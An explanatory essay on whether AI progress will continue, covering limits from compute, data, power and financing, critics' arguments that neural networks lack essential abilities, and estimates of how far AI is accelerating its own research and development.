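Most of the growth rates below come from Epoch AI. The figure for training text comes from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as reported in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). The figure for power comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

| Input | Growth per year | What could slow it |
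|---|---|---|
| Compute for frontier training runs | 5-fold | All of the limits below |
| Length of training runs | 1.4-fold | Runs reach about nine months around 2027 |
| Training text | 2.8-fold | Public text runs short around 2027 |
| Computing power of new chips sold | 2.5-fold | New chip factories take 4 to 5 years |
| Power used by the leading computing site | 2-fold | Grid connections and power plants, perhaps by 2030 |
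| Cost of frontier training runs | 3.5-fold | Revenue and investors' confidence |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5-fold | No clear date |

The fivefold figure is an average since 2020 in Epoch AI's data, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. It may not describe 2026 well, because developers have stopped publishing the details needed to estimate it. The largest run Epoch AI has estimated is still Grok 4, from 2025.

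**Training time** is the closest to its limit. Epoch AI calculates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth in compute would slow to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

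**Public text** may run short at about the same time. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock at roughly 300 trillion tokens, 20 times what Meta used for Llama 3 that year. If the amount used doubles every eight months, it will reach that limit in about three years. Developers can repeat good text, add video, or have models write new material and practise on tasks with checkable answers, so the shortage will probably make pretraining less efficient but not stop it. Robot recordings are scarcer, but companies can make more.

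### Chips, buildings and power

By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The leading AI companies' computing power has grown faster than the supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

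They would then have almost nothing left to take from other users. Continued fourfold growth would require worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Training also competes with paying customers for the same chips. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Software can help meet some of this demand. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while the underlying compute grew 2.6-fold.

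Larger projects take longer to build. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors also want to see a return on one project before paying for a much larger one. Epoch AI therefore expected compute growth to slow soon, and the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips to arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

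Spending growth has not slowed so far. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made that forecast, and has since grown about threefold a year on average. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Planned sites suggest slower growth ahead. The largest existing site has the computing power of about 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, the record would double about every 11 months, unless another company builds something bigger first.

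Electricity is the most disputed limit. The consultancy Gartner warns that access to power could become the main constraint by 2030, according to *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* (Amir, 2026). But a general power shortage is unlikely to stop growth in 2027. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count over 24 gigawatts of data centres in advanced construction for delivery that year, at just 40 sites. Most are more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already installed outside. The investor Brad Gerstner expects only about 25 gigawatts in total in 2027, roughly half their forecast, but even that would be 13 times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues suggest that chips could run short instead.

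### Whether the money will last

AI companies' revenue is growing about as fast as their spending on compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

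Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier. Quarter-over-quarter growth fell from 144% to 47%, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), but at 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow nearly fivefold in a year. Most of the company's $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge, and its operating loss was $567 million.

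*Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spending over $895 billion, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. If all $448 billion went on compute and spending kept quadrupling every year, the money would last only until late 2028. Spread through 2030, it would support growth of about 50% a year. Anthropic will presumably sign more contracts, but the existing ones don't guarantee growth near the recent rate.

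The companies that build most of the data centres have less room to build faster. Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year, while the cash their businesses generate has grown about 23%. Epoch AI calculated that, at these rates, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. All five companies are profitable, but after that they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding at this pace.

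Lenders have so far been willing to finance the growth in AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's data centres and chips, under a programme announced when the company's revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Most of the loans depended on a richer company's promise to cover part of the losses. The chip supplier Broadcom backed $30 billion of the debt for chips, and lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of that. They wanted 8.5% on another $4.5 billion that had no such backing and ranked lower for repayment. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute.

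Investors have since become less confident. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, and they weaken the companies whose guarantees reassure lenders. But builders will probably finish most of the sites already under construction. Because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, a funding squeeze that began now would mainly reduce the compute available from late 2028.

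### If compute growth halved

Suppose the growth rate of compute halves on a logarithmic scale, from fivefold to about 2.2-fold a year, which is close to the current growth rate of chip sales. The effect on capability depends on how much algorithmic progress slows as a result. Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. If compute is the only limit on those experiments, the rate of algorithmic progress eventually halves too, and horizons take twice as long to double.

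They also consider a version in which the number of researchers matters and OpenAI's staff keeps growing by 60% a year. Horizon growth then falls by about 45% instead of 50%. In the most optimistic case, algorithms keep improving at their old rate whatever happens to compute, perhaps because AI takes over much of the researchers' work. Using the earlier split between compute and algorithms, growth then falls by only 28%. The table applies each assumption to METR's January estimate of 131 days per doubling, the more cautious of those two figures, starting from a 40-hour horizon in late 2026:

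| Assumption | Doubling time | Years to a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 131 days | 2.0 |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms unaffected | 182 days | 2.8 |
| Compute growth halves, researcher numbers keep rising | 238 days | 3.7 |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms depend only on compute | 262 days | 4.0 |

Two thousand hours is about a year of full-time work. A slowdown that began in 2029 would come too late to delay this milestone on METR's trend, but would still delay longer tasks and more reliable performance. Whitfill and colleagues found the same pattern when they used OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. They projected that the 50% horizon would reach one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and that the 80% horizon would reach it seven years later than it otherwise would.

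Those dates already look too late, because the forecast started from the older seven-month doubling time. Horizons have grown faster since 2024 without any clear acceleration in compute, which also counts against the assumption that they grow in proportion to compute. But the comparison of model families showed some sign of diminishing returns at the largest sizes. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

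Even in the slowest row, where horizons double every 262 days, they grow about sevenfold in two years. If spending on chips stopped rising, each year's spending would still buy about 49% more computing power than the previous year's, and companies could keep experimenting with the chips they already had. In the long run, computing power would grow about 1.5-fold a year, roughly a quarter of the recent pace on a logarithmic scale. If horizons slowed in proportion, they would double about every 17 months and grow 2.6-fold in two years. Given METR's wide error ranges, observers could easily mistake growth that slow for a plateau.

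## Asking whether an essential ability is missing

Even with plenty of chips and money, progress could stop if neural networks lack some ability that further training can't give them. Several well-known researchers think such an ability is missing, though they disagree about which one.

Their arguments tend to treat three claims as one: today's models lack the ability, more of the same training can't produce it, and general intelligence requires it. A plateau follows only if all three are true, and a model's failure on a test directly supports only the first. Early language models, for example, were bad at multiplying long numbers. Training might never have fixed this completely, but it stopped mattering once models could use a calculator, because hardly any job requires doing long multiplication in one's head.

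### Marcus on unreliable generalization

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks learn patterns well but apply them unreliably outside the range of their training examples. In a 2025 interview with Leah Hoffmann, he said that networks, as people usually use them, are function approximators, meaning that they fit the examples without necessarily finding the rule behind them.

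One of Marcus's early experiments shows the difference. A simple network learned to copy binary numbers from examples that were all even, and so all ended in 0. Anyone who understood the task would copy 1111 correctly, but the network tended to give 1110, because the unit for the last digit had only learned to output 0.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus still sees weaknesses in planning, reasoning and generalization, and defends a 2025 Apple paper that found them in reasoning models. The Apple researchers used puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. The models did well with a few discs but failed almost completely at around ten, even when the instructions included a procedure for solving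 the puzzle.

Critics replied that the models had hit limits on the length of their answers, and that the models could easily write a short program to solve the puzzle for any number of discs. Marcus considers the replies weak, and one widely shared rebuttal turned out to be an AI-written joke full of errors. But the point about programs is serious, because it resembles Marcus's own remedy of "neurosymbolic" hybrids, in which a network recognises patterns and conventional software applies rules exactly. He argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that AI companies had already begun building such hybrids.

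A small experiment supports the case for hybrids. For *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger wrote a puzzle solver with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. They then combined it with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest on those puzzles with 24%, and the combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

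Marcus may therefore be right about networks on their own, but progress need not stall. A coding agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the result is already a hybrid of sorts, and developers can train it in the usual cycle. The weakness is easier to see in robots, which can't delegate grasping an object to a tool like a calculator. Some robot models fail at familiar tasks when somebody moves the camera.

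A network without code tools could prove Marcus wrong by staying accurate on problems that are much longer than any in its training, or arranged differently. Agents would rule out a plateau if they handled the unusual cases in a job as dependably as experienced staff, even if they used tools to do it.

### LeCun on models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, objects to what language models learn from. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", networks that predict what will happen next in the physical world. Such a model could predict the result of each of several possible actions, and a planner could choose the best action.

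LeCun supports this by comparing a child's data with a language model's. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 115 trillion bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a leading model. The child has also learned things people rarely write down, such as what happens when a full cup tips.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), which LeCun helped to develop, shows that the idea can work. The network trained on more than a million hours of video, then on just 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control a robot arm in laboratories that were not in its training data, picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts.

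But models trained mainly on text and images have learned more about the physical world than one would expect from this argument. GPT-6 Astra narrowly beat the best trained policy on RoboDojo without any robot training, though it rarely managed the precise tasks, as LeCun would expect. But robot developers are already adding what he says is missing. NVIDIA's GR00T 2, for example, predicts future camera images as well as movements. LeCun's argument is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that training on text will lead to capable robots than to expect the whole cycle to stall. It also matters less for desk work, much of which doesn't involve handling objects.

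LeCun makes a separate argument about long answers. Like Ord, he assumes a constant failure rate, but he applies it to each token a model writes. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a week-long task and succeeds half the time. Under this assumption, it would make only about one fatal mistake per 144,000 tokens. Models almost certainly make errors more often than that, but they notice many of them and go back to correct them, which the argument leaves out.

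LeCun would be wrong about text if a model trained mostly on text could control an ordinary robot in real time in an unfamiliar kitchen as well as a model trained on video could.

### Sutton on learning from experience

Supporters of scaling often cite Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, but Sutton doubts that language models will lead to general intelligence. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that these models learn to predict what a person would say, whereas animals learn to predict what will happen. In his view, a model that predicts text has no goal in the world, so events can't show that it was wrong. Animals also keep learning throughout their lives, while developers largely fix a model's weights before releasing it.

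Experiments suggest that ordinary networks are bad at learning indefinitely. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 tasks in sequence, each of which required it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the same as that of a much simpler linear model. The researchers prevented the decline by continually resetting a small number of little-used units. The experiment supports the claim that standard training lacks something, but the fix was a modest change to the training method.

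Reinforcement learning also answers part of Sutton's objection. When a model edits a program and the tests fail, it has a goal and gets feedback that its attempt didn't work. Pretraining on human text helps the model succeed some of the time, which gives the algorithm something to reward. Sutton's objection still partly applies, because developers choose the tasks and the rewards, and most of the learning ends before anyone uses the model.

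In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and the DeepMind researcher David Silver described agents that would learn over months or years from rewards measured in the world, such as a person's heart rate or exam results. Developers could try to build such agents from language models. If a model first trained to imitate text kept improving for months from the results of its own work, without people setting its tasks and rewards, it would be hard to argue that imitation was a dead end.

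### Chollet and the ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, has turned his criticism into a series of tests. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. According to The Decoder, he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

The first ARC-AGI set came out with that proposal. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that every puzzle is different, so memorised answers don't help, and that the puzzles require only basic ideas such as symmetry and the persistence of objects. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

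ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its tasks often require several rules at once and take people about five minutes each. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every task was solved by at least two members of the public without training.

ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. The designers checked that random play couldn't complete the later levels even in a million moves. They also tried to make every game new. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs.

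The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people, so trying everything lowers it, but thinking between moves does not. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 people on 135 games.

The table shows the best-known results. ARC Prize's results page lists most of the 2026 scores. The December 2025 costs come from ARC Prize (2025), and the Opus 4.8 result comes from Backlist.

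| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | About 20% | – |
| | 2024 | Best contest entry | 53.5% | – |
| | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 87.5% | – |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Spring 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 1–2% | – |
| | November 2025 | Contest winner | 24% | $0.20 per task |
| | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 per task |
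| | December 2025 | Poetiq | 54% | $30 per task |
| | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | – |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| | Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | About $10,000 in total |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% | $26,098 in total |
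| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's setup | 99.9% | $18,817 in total |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's setup | 100% | – |

The two setups differ mainly in what the model keeps from one move to the next. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses the record when it grows too long. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's setup even with its reasoning effort set to none.

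OpenAI's setup seems fair for judging whether a model can learn a new game, since human players also remember why they made their last move. The standard setup is better for comparing different companies' models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports standard-setup scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, so no model has yet saturated the games without help from its developer's software.

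### What the repeated saturation shows

Leading scores passed 85% about five years after ARC-AGI-1 launched, within 15 months of ARC-AGI-2's launch, and within six months of ARC-AGI-3's. The designers were right at each launch that the best models couldn't do the tasks, but it would have been wrong to conclude that neural networks never would.

Chollet (2025) made a narrower criticism in a talk abstract, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*: "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." The ARC Prize Foundation reports that in March 2026, models with pretraining alone still did poorly even on the first puzzles. The breakthrough came when developers trained models to reason at length before answering. If they had only scaled up the method of 2023, progress on these tests might well have plateaued.

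Chollet and the foundation also think high scores overstate what models have learned. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The test puzzles would then differ from the training puzzles only in their details. The foundation found a clue that Google's Gemini 3 was already familiar with ARC puzzles. The puzzle data represents colours as numbers, and the model's reasoning correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the instructions didn't include ARC's colour code.

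Other results support this. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, and nobody would call a system that small generally intelligent. Success on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles doesn't guarantee success on ARC-AGI-3's games either. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Differences in setup could explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it.

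Training on similar games can't fully explain the latest scores, because a player still has to discover each game's rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. Opus 5 did something similar in July, translating games into algebra, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

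Efficiency can also be measured by cost. Astra's 99.9% run would have cost about $140 per game if the test had used all 135 games, but it used only some of them, so the actual figure was higher. The designers meant people to finish a game in about 20 minutes, so by this measure people were still far more efficient in September, though costs like Astra's have been falling quickly.

The best time to test Chollet's argument is the day a new version of ARC-AGI launches, because existing models can't have trained on a new type of task that the designers have kept secret. If they immediately matched people at a similar cost, it would be very hard to argue that they depend on practice with similar tasks. But leading models scored near zero when ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 launched. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which will test the invention of new ideas, in early 2027.

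### Learning on the job

In most jobs, unlike in a series of unrelated 20-minute games, people use what they learned from earlier tasks. A new accountant gradually learns which clients send incomplete records and what the boss means by "soon", and works much faster after a year. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so whatever it learns at work has to fit into its context (the text it can take into account at one time) or into files it can read later.

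Context and files are enough for short-term learning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving reasoning and condensing long records tripled GPT-5.6's scores without changing the model. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game with both settings on, while no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup.

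*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system whose agents do much the same with files. They try a few moves, then record confirmed rules, ruled-out ideas and reusable scripts in files that remain when the context fills up. The system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games, using an open model on one graphics card for nine hours.

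It is less clear that notes would work over months. They suit rules like "the blue key opens the blue door", but an experienced worker also has a feel for a project that would be hard to write down. That feel is probably part of why METR's engineers were much faster than outside contractors when working on METR's own code.

Developers could also retrain the weights on records of the work. Training on new material can damage older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, so developers usually mix in old material. If a company's records are confidential, it would need its own version of the model. A big advantage of retraining over teaching people is that every copy of the model can then use what one copy learned.

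General intelligence may not require continuous learning. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 at intervals of roughly two to three months. If each new version could learn from the last few months' work, an employer might hardly notice that the model doesn't learn between releases. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, though, a model that can't store new long-term memories isn't AGI, however useful it is.

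A company could test this by assigning an agent to one project for six months, then giving the same new tasks to that agent and to a fresh copy of the same model. If the experienced agent worked several times faster, as experienced people do, that would largely resolve the worry for that kind of work. If it had no advantage even after retraining, there would be good reason to think an essential ability was missing.

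### New mathematics as a test of originality

Another common objection is that models only recombine what people have written. *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »* (Imperatrice, August 2026) reports the view of Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that current models can't make the intellectual "leap" to a new idea. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this, because a proof that nobody has found can't be in the training data.

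High scores on mathematics benchmarks are weaker evidence of originality. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The best score when that tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). This is a huge gain in skill, but the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI released on 23 November 2026. No one had proved this before, although the problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each formula has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms.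 The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that needs only around n³ steps for n rows. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of n.

A day later, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two n-by-n tables grows with n. When n is 10,000, the school method takes about a trillion steps. Ignoring constant factors, the previous best exponent of about 2.37 implies three billion, and 9/4 implies one billion. Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2, so a model that merely repeated expert opinion would have been wrong. This makes the proof unusually good evidence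 of originality.

These proofs refute the claim that neural networks can't go beyond what people already know. They also made some careful scepticism out of date. In August, Schneier (2026) wrote in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The article also mentioned an attempt by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. By the end of November, Levent Alpöge had proved the hypothesis with Claude's help.

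It is harder to say what the results imply about other work, because a computer can check a proof line by line, which makes mathematics among the best subjects for reinforcement learning and very large-scale search. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. That is about 440 years of full-time work if an agent's hour counts the same as a person's. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the main idea after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

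Marcus objected on X that nobody knew how many attempts had failed, and that there was no evidence such success would carry over to work that is harder to check. Failed attempts don't make a proof less correct, but they matter for judging efficiency. His second point is stronger, because the evidence is much less impressive for work that can't be checked quickly. For example, METR found that none of the AI-designed tests were useful.

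Even when answers can be checked quickly, AI won't necessarily produce new ideas. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how many independent solutions it has in whole numbers and fractions. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes how AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November, using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

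People also chose all these problems. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, says the real product of mathematics is human understanding, and theorems and proofs are what it leaves behind that can be counted. Much of what mathematicians contribute is deciding what is worth proving and inventing concepts that others find useful. An AI could show that kind of originality by proposing a concept that mathematicians then used for years in problems the AI had never worked on. It is too early to see this with the recent proofs, which are only weeks or months old.

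## Estimating how far AI speeds up its own development

If neural networks lack an essential ability, someone has to invent a way to add it, and AI now does a growing share of the work at the companies trying to do so. Better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which could bring general intelligence sooner than any steady trend suggests. This feedback could also weaken, because researchers find the easy improvements first and need scarce chips to test the hard ones.

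### A model of the feedback

Suppose AI does all the research at a company that never buys another chip. Progress then comes only from better algorithms, and we can count it in doublings of their efficiency. Each doubling gives the company more AI labour for finding the next one, but the next one is also harder to find. If the last doubling took time T, the next takes:

T × k / m^s

Each doubling of efficiency takes k times as much research as the last, so k measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each doubling also multiplies the company's AI labour by m. An algorithm that does the same work with half the compute lets the company run twice as many copies of its AI, so m is at least 2, and it is higher if the copies are also better researchers. The exponent s, between 0 and 1, sets how much extra labour helps when the supply of chips for experiments stays the same. Doubling the labour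 doubles the research done if s = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if s = 0.5.

Progress accelerates if m^s is greater than k, stays steady if they are equal, and fades if m^s is smaller. In these examples, the first doubling takes six months:

| k | m | s | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2 | 1 | 20 months | 27 months | Accelerates |
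| 2 | 2 | 1 | 30 months | 60 months | Stays steady |
| 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 49 months | 200 months | Fades |
| 1.6 | 2 | 0.5 | 39 months | 111 months | Fades |
| 1.6 | 4 | 0.5 | 20 months | 27 months | Accelerates |

In the accelerating rows, even infinitely many doublings would take only 30 months. Infinitely many doublings are impossible, because training a model takes time and no algorithm can be infinitely efficient, but ten would already be a thousandfold gain. In the fading rows, algorithms keep improving, but more and more slowly, and a real company would also keep buying chips.

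Figures from before AI helped much give a rough estimate of k. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress was 3.5-fold a year, or 1.8 doublings, and that OpenAI's staff grew 60% a year. If compute for experiments grew fivefold a year and mattered as much as staff, research effort grew by √(1.6 × 5), or about 2.8-fold a year. Progress stayed steady while effort grew, which implies that each doubling needed about 1.8 times as much research as the last. With s at 0.5, the feedback would fade if m is 2 and accelerate if m is 4. But given the error range for algorithmic progress, k could be from 1.2 to 2.8, so we can't tell from the historical record which will happen.

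### Experiments and scarce chips

Testing a new training method may occupy thousands of chips for days, however quickly someone wrote the code. Faster staff can partly make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully, catching faults before a run starts and stopping hopeless runs early. An exponent of 0.5 on labour allows for this, so ten times the labour produces about three times as much research on the same chips.

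The limit could be stricter. If experiments that nobody can shorten take up 40% of a project's time, even infinitely fast staff could finish the project only 2.5 times as fast.

An episode in August suggests that chips are scarce for researchers at OpenAI. The chips allocated to reinforcement learning with models of the same class as its Astra model fell 59.2% in one week, partly because of new security restrictions on Astra. Use by other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the fall, evidently because researchers had other experiments waiting. OpenAI also expects that compute may limit progress more as AI removes other obstacles.

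### Faster staff and faster progress

Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate, which they consider a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026) explains why the two differ in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, and faster researchers improve only the algorithms. Better algorithms, in turn, depend on compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour.

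In the earlier split, compute supplied 56% of progress and algorithms 44%. If staff become 1.7 times as productive and s is 0.5, algorithms improve √1.7, or about 1.3, times as fast. Overall progress is then 0.56 + 0.44 × 1.3, or 1.13, times as fast as before. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast without faster growth in compute, algorithms would have to contribute 1.14 instead of 0.44. That means improving 2.6 times as fast, which takes 2.6², or nearly seven, times the labour.

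| Change | Staff productivity | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff become 1.7 times as productive | 1.7× | 1.3× | 1.13× |
| Overall progress becomes 1.7 times as fast | 6.7× | 2.6× | 1.7× |
| Overall progress doubles | 10.7× | 3.3× | 2× |

With slightly different assumptions, Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires a four- to ninefold increase in labour, then raises this to perhaps tenfold because several months of fast progress have already used up some of the easier ideas.

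A tenfold increase in this sense is enormous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes the equivalent fourfold case as employees doing everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since they would have to coordinate with one another. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, close to the calculated figure. But in METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also warns that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

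### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining staff surveys and data on staffing, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models. METR took no payment but had free access to Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

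The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the points gained per year since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR judged that overall progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling means that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which is in line with the estimate from Lifland and colleagues.

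Outsiders can't check the most important part of METR's assessment. METR says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other AI developers. Anthropic also redacted the reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

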